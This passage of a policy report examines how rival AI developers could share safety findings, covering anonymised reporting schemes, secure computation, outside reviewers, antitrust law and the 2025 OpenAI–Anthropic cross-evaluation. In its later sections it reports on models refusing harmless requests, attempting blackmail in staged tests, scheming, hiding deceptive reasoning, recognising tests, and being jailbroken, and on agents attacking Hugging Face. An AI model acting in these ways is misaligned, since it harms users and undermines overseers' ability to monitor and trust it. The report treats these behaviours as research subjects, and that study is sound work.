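With five developers, B has four rivals. Suppose each is equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the others. The chance that all four say no is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, so the chance that at least one says yes is 15/16. If A says yes, the report is certain to be yes. B's new estimate for A is therefore

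(1/2) ÷ (15/16) = 8/15, or about 53%.

B's estimate began at 50%, so B has learned very little about A. The estimate would be 67% with three developers and 57% with four. The report is still useful to B because it suggests that counting written mentions may have missed something and that a probe is worth trying.

The protection depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for A, B and C:

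- Even odds. If B had thought each rival only 10% likely to say yes, a positive report from a group of five would raise its estimate for A to 29%.
- Independence. If all five train their models in much the same way, their answers may rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where all five are bound to give the same answer, one report reveals everything.
- No private deals. If B and two other developers that said no compare their answers, only two suspects remain, and the estimate for each is 67%.
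- A fixed group. Suppose four developers take part in March and the report is no. A fifth joins in June and the report turns to yes. Everyone will suspect the newcomer.

A negative report reveals every developer's answer, because it means they all said no. With five developers, each equally likely to say yes or no, this happens about 3% of the time. The developers might accept this because "no" is the less embarrassing answer.

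A bigger problem is that the rule rewards lying. A developer that says yes learns nothing from the report, because it already knows what the report will be, but one that falsely says no finds out whether any rival said yes. The intermediary can remove this reward by telling each developer privately whether at least one *other* developer said yes, so that a developer's own answer doesn't affect what it hears. Developers may still lie for other reasons. In a group of five, after a positive reply, the estimated probability that any one rival said yes still rises to only 53%.

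The developers also need to choose their question carefully. All twelve models that Li and colleagues tested could tell tests from real use better than chance. If the developers' new models are similar, everyone would probably answer yes when asked whether their model can do this, and they would learn nothing. A better question might be whether the model scores above 0.85 on an agreed set of transcripts. The developers would have to settle the threshold beforehand.

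### Calculating on data that nobody reads

If A, B and C use secure multi-party computation, they don't need an intermediary that sees their data. The simplest form of this technique requires only addition.

Suppose the three scores, multiplied by 100, are 88 for A, 62 for B and 81 for C, and the developers want the average. Each splits its score into three random-looking pieces. A chooses 412, 903 and 773, which add up to 2,088. The developers agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum, so these pieces stand for 88. B splits 62 into 350, 241 and 471, and C splits 81 into 699, 158 and 224. Each developer then keeps one of its pieces and gives one to each of the others:

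- A holds 412, 350 and 699, and announces 461.
- B holds 903, 241 and 158, and announces 302.
- C holds 773, 471 and 224, and announces 468.

The announced numbers add up to 1,231. The last three digits, 231, are the sum of the three scores, so the average is 77. The pieces that B received from A and C were random numbers, so B cannot work out either score from those pieces alone.

The average still reveals information about the individual scores. B can subtract its own 62 from the total of 231 and learn that A and C average 84.5, well above its own result. If A and B compare their scores, they can work out C's exactly. With only two developers, an average would reveal each one's score to the other. Computation therefore removes the need to trust an intermediary with the data, but the results can still give away secrets, so the developers should agree on which results are safe to reveal before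 they choose the software.

It can't detect a false score either. If B enters 82 instead of 62, the arithmetic still works but the average is wrong. More complicated calculations are also much slower than addition. Averaging three scores is easy, but running A's probe on C's model while hiding both would be a substantial engineering project. For a first session, an intermediary that A, B and C all trust is probably the better choice.

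### Which subjects expose least

Choosing a different research topic can reduce the need for secrecy. The most thorough analysis of this concerns governments, whose secrets differ from those of companies. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider what a state risks by working on AI safety with a rival in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The research may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, reveal sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

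Shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI seem particularly suitable subjects for joint research. Both have a precedent in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests while remaining rivals. In the early 1960s the US also shared basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. These early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

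For A, B and C, the equivalent of the lock is a test protocol, which they can develop on an openly available model. They might base its use on the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The observed country can inspect the aircraft for unapproved sensors or supply its own plane. Similarly, A could inspect B's prompts and then let B run them on A's model, or A could run them itself.

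Other subjects are riskier to discuss. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities can involve classified information.

The table extends this reasoning to companies. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much each subject exposes.

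| Subject, from least to most exposing | What a developer gives away | A suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for assessing risk, arranging outside audits and checking staff | How the company organises its safety work | Publication |
| A standard form for reporting incidents | Almost nothing until someone fills it in | Publication of the form, a private channel for the reports |
| Protocols for tests and for verifying claims | A method, which the developers can try on an open model | Publication, or open joint research |
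| Scores from unreleased models | How capable the next model is, and perhaps when it will appear | A trusted intermediary or secure computation |
| Safeguard failures without a fix | A method of attack | A small group with permitted subjects and uses |
| Tests for weapons-related capabilities | Details that could help someone build a weapon | A small group of vetted specialists, with government advice |
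| Training methods that make a model safer | Possibly a better product | A contract between two developers, or no sharing |

Cybersecurity firms already publish general advice and share the working details only within smaller, closed groups. Publishing is still best when it is safe, because developers outside those groups can then use the results too.

The parts of A's finding belong in three separate rows. The probe method can go to everyone. The score of 0.88 should go to an intermediary. The stage of training at which the score jumped is the most valuable part for B and C, and the hardest for A to give up. A might share it only after the others had reported a jump of their own, or might tell them only whether the jump came before or after the model learned from human ratings.

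### Outsiders who see private material

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to acting as a trusted intermediary between frontier developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and their models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR published one report on all four.

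The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and until a company had approved its disclosures, it could leave without any announcement. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

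These terms probably made it easier for four rivals to take part, but they also limit what readers can infer. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the public would not know. Allowing withdrawal would also spoil the yes-or-no exercise, because developers that said yes could leave before the intermediary reported. A, B and C could allow anyone to withdraw but have the intermediary announce how many had started.

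Reviewers also build up knowledge from one job to the next. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it used new non-public material from the company and some it had kept from an earlier review. Keeping material makes a reviewer better informed, but if the reviewer works with several rivals, the contract should specify whether it may use developer A's material when it assesses developer B. A reviewer who has seen A's training records may ask B unusually good questions, and B could learn something about A from the questions alone.

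The most intensive review of a single company took place after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published a joint report on 26 August. The terms, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set them out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, were detailed:

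- Scope. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. Their agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.
- Access. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Most were too long to read in full, so the reviewers left much of the analysis to AI agents running on an OpenAI model, which they found often unreliable, and inspected a small number of excerpts themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The reviewers couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.
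- Payment. METR took no fee. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.
- Publication. The reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others.

The reviewers' findings changed as OpenAI gave them more access. OpenAI had planned on two days of access and first supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided a much fuller set, and they substantially expanded and revised the report. A reviewer who sees only what the company selects may describe that material accurately and still get the incident wrong, so A, B and C should let their intermediary choose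 which test results to inspect.

The excluded questions are the ones a rival would most like answered. To judge whether its own agents might do something similar, B needs to know what in the training encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations of root causes as well as basic facts, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Six days were enough for a narrower account, but training is also the subject on which a developer has the most to hide.

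Both METR's pilot report and the August report open with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. A facilitator could attach a similar statement to the summary of a session between A, B and C, so that the companies could keep their secrets and readers would know whether the missing parts mattered. The statement's value depends on the judgement of whoever writes it, and METR calls its own decisions on this subjective. Wijk and colleagues also say that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

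In September 2026 developers pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. If they do, an evaluator could search a company's records directly instead of relying on what its staff chose to hand over. But evaluators might still need permission to publish, as employees with full access do. An evaluator with this much access to several rivals would also know more about the competition than any of their employees, so the companies might insist on a different person for each developer and let these evaluators share only agreed findings with each other.

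## What competition law allows rivals to discuss

Developers A, B and C could break competition law without revealing any secrets, because the law also limits what rivals may agree to do. No court appears to have ruled on a safety session between AI developers, so the best available guides are statutes, rulings about other industries, and the opinions of officials and lawyers, some of whom advise or invest in technology companies.

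### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on agreements between competitors, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement between at least two companies. A developer that decides by itself to postpone a release doesn't violate Section 1, even if its customers wait as long as they would under an agreement. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from what companies said and did.

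Felstead explains that courts judge these agreements by two main standards. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without asking whether it did harm or had a good purpose. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall under this rule. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Most antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, and A, B and C would much prefer it because a court would then consider their reasons.

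Reassurance from one federal agency removes only part of the antitrust risk, because others can still sue. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can also sue, and so can businesses and individuals, who bring most cases. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times its losses.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research by guaranteeing that courts will judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the members also notify the government, they would owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses instead of triple that amount. If a project cost subscribers $10 million, for example, A, B and C would owe $10 million plus legal costs instead of $30 million. They would have to send the notice within 90 days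 of signing a written agreement, and the government would publish the participants' names and the project's general purpose. Developers that want to keep their participation secret would have to give up the lower damages.

The Act would probably protect a joint protocol for measuring evaluation awareness, since it covers experiments and exchanges of research information. It doesn't protect exchanges of price or cost information that the research doesn't need, or agreements that restrict how members market their own products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the Act's protection as partial. The Act offers very little protection for a joint delay of releases.

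The main European Union rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official, speaking about pricing algorithms, emphasised that the Commission can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. The EU exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Three frontier developers could easily exceed that, depending on how a regulator defines the market.

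### Four items on one agenda

Suppose the draft agenda for A, B and C has four items: a shared test method, a weakness in A's safeguards, the capability score of B's unreleased model, and a joint delay of releases until the test is ready.

The test method is fairly safe to discuss because the three developers would agree on prompts and scoring, while each would still decide what to release and when. A court would very probably use the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wants the agencies to go further and presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they keep to work such as research, testing and validation.

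A safety test can also control who may sell. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a post on the blog aicentral, points out that a company that helps to set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. In a similar case in 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court later refused to shield the largest of them from an antitrust claim. A, B and C can reduce the risk of shutting out competitors by publishing their method and leaving each company free to use a different one.

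The weakness in A's safeguards is private information, but it is technical. If A reports that prompts written in a certain cipher get past its safeguards, B and C can check their own models without learning anything about A's prices or plans. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq compares sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports to sharing information about cyber threats, which federal agencies already accept. Some lawyers might consider sharing the weakness safer than sharing the test method, because an official statement covers something very similar. A should still leave out the release date of the model that will contain the fix. The three companies should also not agree to stop buying from a supplier whose software caused the problem, because a joint boycott raises separate antitrust problems.

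B's score is much more sensitive because rivals can learn from it how good a product will be before customers can buy it. Suppose A is planning a March release and a price cut because it fears that B is about to overtake it. At the session, A learns that B's model scores 61 on a test where its own scores 80. A can now wait until June and cancel the price cut, which leaves customers worse off even though nobody agreed to anything. Courts usually judge an exchange of information alone under the rule of reason, but a plaintiff can also use the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement.

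The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told the antitrust agencies that sharing forward-looking plans for prices, output or innovation should "remain highly suspect". Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies signalled in early 2026 that they would keep targeting exchanges of competitively sensitive information. A model's score for evaluation awareness is probably less sensitive than its score for programming ability, but either could help a rival guess how close the model is to release.

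The joint delay is the most dangerous item. If A, B and C agree to hold back their models until July, they are agreeing to restrict output. Felstead compares four ways of organising a pause, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause if a model fails certain tests. A court might well condemn this outright.
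- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. This could still work as a coordinated restriction, though an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Lawyers can disagree about whether the per se rule would apply to a safety pause. Courts sometimes don't apply it when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product can't exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court relied on the second reason in a case about college football, since teams can't play without common rules. A, B and C could make the first argument more easily than the second, because each can sell a model without the others' help.

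Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition. A, B and C would have a stronger case if they could show that a delay improved competition, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry they trust, but that would be hard to prove.

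The legal risk rises along the list because the developers give up more of their independence. If they share a common test or warn each other about a weakness, each still makes its own commercial decisions. Sharing a score helps a company predict its rival's next move, and a joint delay replaces three companies' separate decisions with a single shared one.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between developers "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part, but it would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. But he added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", according to the Los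 Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said on 15 September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from competitors, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. PYMNTS reported that some smaller technology companies had the same worry. The worry is reasonable, because large developers can absorb the cost of new safety rules more easily than a start-up can, and an exemption would also let them coordinate with each other.

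Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work, and said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". As of 17 September, none had asked for one. According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver for certain conversations.

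Two former enforcers also opposed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He also thought companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted rejected a formal exemption too, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. One of them said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

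The two sides were partly talking about different things. Kanter's argument is convincing for the test method and the security weakness, which A, B and C could probably discuss under existing law. It doesn't help them with a joint delay, where Amodei's concern about legal risk is well founded. Ferguson's objection is strongest on the separate question of whether the public should want rivals to have the power to agree on a delay.

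The risk is real even without government action. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' products filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the same article, explains that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. Their case relies heavily on public statements, including the executives' endorsements of Amodei's essay. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a pact, but private minutes of a similar conversation could be much stronger evidence.

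### What the 2014 cybersecurity statement covers

Woodward's remarks drew on an April 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical material, such as signs of an attack, malware signatures and defensive measures. This material differs from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans, which rivals could use to weaken competition.

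The same reasoning applies easily to a jailbreak. It applies a little less easily to the finding that A's model recognises tests, which is technical but doesn't involve an attack. It probably doesn't apply to the pace of development, because when A tells B how soon it will train or release its next model, it is discussing output and strategy, which the statement's reasoning leaves out.

The statement also has limited legal force. It describes how two agencies intend to use their discretion, and a court may find it persuasive, but it doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing. A, B and C could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The letter would give them more certainty about their own project, but it would have the same limits.

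In September 2026 Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. The two agencies had already withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and they asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The think tank ICLE proposed restoring the old safe harbour for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and adding one of 25% for research. If A, B and C each had 10% of the market, their combined 30% would be too large for either. State attorneys general also submitted their own priorities, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), so federal guidance alone would not settle the matter.

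Neither the update nor the replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division, so Woodward's position may not last.

### The Banks–Schiff amendment

Two senators had proposed an exemption before Amodei's essay. On 13 July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record for 13 July 2026 contains two exemptions:

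- Organisations could exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk, in good faith and exclusively to study or reduce that risk.
- They could coordinate a delay or limit on developing, testing or releasing AI, if they first gave the attorney general written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The risks include AI that helps people build weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, or escapes oversight through deceptive or evasive behaviour. A model that recognises tests could fall into the last group, so A, B and C could probably have used the first exemption for the test method and the weakness, and perhaps for B's score if the research needed it. They would have needed the second exemption for a joint delay. It requires developers to notify the attorney general but not to get approval, which gives them a lot of freedom, because courts usually condemn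 such agreements outright.

Other parts of the amendment are stricter. Only an insubstantial part of the information could serve another purpose, and each recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses. The information-sharing exemption doesn't cover price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs. The developers would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. If B's engineers used A's training details to improve their model's programming, B could lose its protection. Subscribers could still sue, and the companies might spend a lot on the case even if they won.

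The amendment had not become law by early December. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but had not voted on it. The next day, a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed by 50 to 46. The House passed its own version on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, so the idea may have come closer to success than the official record shows.

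Until Congress acts, A, B and C have to plan a session under existing law. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass a final defence bill by the end of the year. Public debate about the bill's AI provisions was mostly about chip exports to China, judging by *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and will have a new chance to set rules for AI, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026).

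### What a facilitator can do

A facilitator can make an unlawful exchange less likely, and make it easier to show later that the discussion was about safety. Five precautions are particularly useful:

- A fixed agenda. It should name a narrow research question and exclude prices, customers, costs, training budgets and release dates. The joint delay comes off the agenda for A, B and C. The facilitator stops the conversation if someone brings it up anyway.
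- Counsel in the room. Each company's lawyer approves the agenda beforehand and interrupts if the discussion leaves it. If the others carry on, that company's staff should object aloud and leave.
- Minutes. They should record the subjects, the research decisions and the fact that each company will make its own decisions about releases. Participants should write them on the assumption that a judge may read them, since the Chatham House Rule doesn't override a court order.
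- Screened data. A trusted intermediary can remove release dates and individual scores before anyone else sees the results.
- Open admission. Any developer able to do the work should be able to join on published terms, so that the test doesn't become a way to shut out smaller rivals. The group can still keep an unfixed weakness among fewer people, as long as it has a security reason for doing so.

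An intermediary reduces the risk only if its results don't help rivals coordinate. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500, each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were also supplying private data. In 2025, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. Both cases concern prices, and the Atlantic City ruling found only that the claims were plausible, but they suggest that passing data through a third party doesn't necessarily make it safe to share.

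None of these precautions makes an unlawful agreement lawful, because the agreement itself is the offence. If A, B and C agree to wait until July, they are still restricting output, even with lawyers present and an open door. They can instead publish their evidence and let each company decide separately whether to wait. They can also jointly ask the government to require a delay, since US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

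The facilitator can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for two cartels of chemical producers. AC-Treuhand sold no chemicals, but it had collected the producers' sales data, offered to moderate when tensions arose and encouraged them to compromise. Much of this resembles a facilitator's ordinary work. So if one developer says privately that it would delay its release if a rival did the same, the facilitator should refuse to pass the message on.

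## Joint safety work the developers organised themselves

Rival developers have sometimes worked on safety together without hiring a facilitator. If that works well enough, developers A, B and C could save the cost of one. There are three recent cases: a cross-evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, a paper signed by researchers from several rival companies, and talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about a standards body. The first two date from 2025, and the participants' own papers provide direct evidence about them. The talks took place in 2026, and most information about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

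### Where outsiders were involved

Outsiders played some part in both of the 2025 cases. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) thank four people for "facilitating" the cross-evaluation. Three worked at OpenAI, and the fourth was Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper doesn't explain what he did. Since the other three were OpenAI staff, he probably helped to arrange the exercise rather than run discussions as a neutral party. Apollo wasn't a complete outsider, because it had helped OpenAI design some of the tests OpenAI ran on Anthropic's models.

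Outsiders did much more for the joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Balesni at Apollo. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that the two of them wrote the paper with advice from Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Mediators sometimes work in a similar way, drafting a single text and collecting each side's comments on it.

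Press reports on the 2026 talks mention no convener, facilitator or mediator.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published separate reports on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale, and each company used the other's public API. Each also relaxed some of its own models' external safety filters, because they would have blocked the test prompts. The tests therefore measured the models' behaviour without all the protections in ChatGPT and the Claude app.

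The two developers had unequal access to the models' reasoning. Anthropic could not use any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI (2025) quotes several passages of Opus 4's reasoning.

Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user and held long conversations with each model, starting from 250 written scenarios. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful tasks, usually in response to a simple, direct request. In most of the tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. It was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, which it did in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a staged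 scenario that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with the other models' figures.

OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

- Following instructions. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores.
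- Jailbreaks. OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 disguises each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its automatic grader.
- Facts from memory. Without access to the web, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also invented more.
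- Scheming. OpenAI ran 13 staged tasks, 100 times each, in which a model had a reason to lie or break a rule. On average o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

A model that schemes in every run of one task and never in the other twelve has an average scheming rate of 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes in 7.7% of runs of every task. These are very different problems for a developer to fix. OpenAI therefore also counted the tasks in which each model never schemed, schemed in less than 5% of runs, and schemed in less than 50%.

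The exercise also had the same problem as A, B and C. In some runs, Opus 4 and o3 wrote that they might be in a test, which OpenAI acknowledges makes their behaviour harder to interpret. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it went on to deceive. If models differ in the same way when they suspect a test, developer B's method of counting written mentions would miss more cases in some companies' models than in others'.

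### The trouble with home-made tests

Each company mostly used tests that it had built for its own models, and this probably distorted the results in both directions.

Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only format that it had optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using software tools in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues are almost certain that the unfamiliar format was the cause. A sabotage test, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing, used each company's own tool format but discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, and Anthropic attributes most of this gap to differences in how capable the models were in that set-up. The scores alone could therefore make Claude look more dangerous, although OpenAI's models may have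 been working under a handicap.

OpenAI's scheming tasks may have had the opposite bias. OpenAI developed almost all of them by looking for situations where its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved, so the tasks might be better at catching misbehaviour by OpenAI's models than by Anthropic's.

Sometimes there was no obviously fair way to compare the models. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model had to tutor students in maths without giving them the answers, even when they tried to trick it. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which the Claude models lack. With this message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison so that every model had the same kind of instructions, which put its own models at a disadvantage. It could equally have given each model the best set-up available to customers, which would have favoured OpenAI.

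Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as precise comparisons. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) nevertheless reported that o3 had shown the most robust behaviour. Anthropic's results don't fully support that ranking, since o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models when tested with a second automated auditor. A developer that joins a published cross-evaluation should expect outsiders to rank the participants despite such warnings.

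The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Anthropic said it learned about weaknesses in its models and improved its tests. OpenAI said it was useful to have outsiders confirm what it had seen internally, but that Anthropic's findings generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. The exercise may therefore have changed OpenAI's plans very little.

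The scores are a poor guide to either company's current models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, Anthropic had already tested Opus 4.1, and newer models have since replaced all six models tested. Neither company appears to have published a second round in 2026. Bowman and colleagues had expected closely coordinated work to be a small part of Anthropic's safety evaluations, because it takes a lot of organising. They thought releasing the tests publicly would reach more developers. Public release would work well for a finished test, but not for one a company wants to keep out of its rivals' training data, or for a model it hasn't released.

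### A paper that needed no private data

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, of whom 22 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, one at Meta and one at Amazon. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

The paper is about models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second system can read these steps and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this might work. The first is that models have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. Most frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a series of layers for each word. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model has written, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to appear there in some form. The second reason is that models often write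 out their reasoning on easier tasks too, though this tendency could disappear.

Developers could unintentionally lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Heavy training that rewards only correct answers may push the reasoning away from readable English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking acceptable may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. A new kind of model might reason internally without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how readable and informative the reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

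If one developer keeps its model's reasoning readable while a rival adopts a faster design that hides it, the first may lose customers for being careful. Competitors have good reason to discuss this problem together, but the paper doesn't resolve it. It recommends that each developer weigh the matter for itself and warns that firm promises to preserve readable reasoning might prevent better safety methods. This approach probably made the paper much easier to sign, and it avoids the antitrust problems of an agreement to restrict products.

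The paper apparently required no private data, since it reports no new experiments and readers can check its arguments against published research. The companies' researchers may have used private experience to judge which threats were realistic, but none of them had to show a rival an unpublished figure. A, B and C could use the same approach to write a joint statement on how to report evaluation awareness, but A would not learn from it whether the jump in its own model's training also happened at B.

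Work on the subject continued, mostly inside individual companies. Korbak later noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss it in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI researchers proposed a new metric and a broad set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* still recommended that the industry develop standards for measuring monitorability. The earlier paper may have encouraged some of this work, but OpenAI researchers, including Baker, had already published on monitoring reasoning in March 2025 and might well have continued without it.

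### The talks on a standards authority

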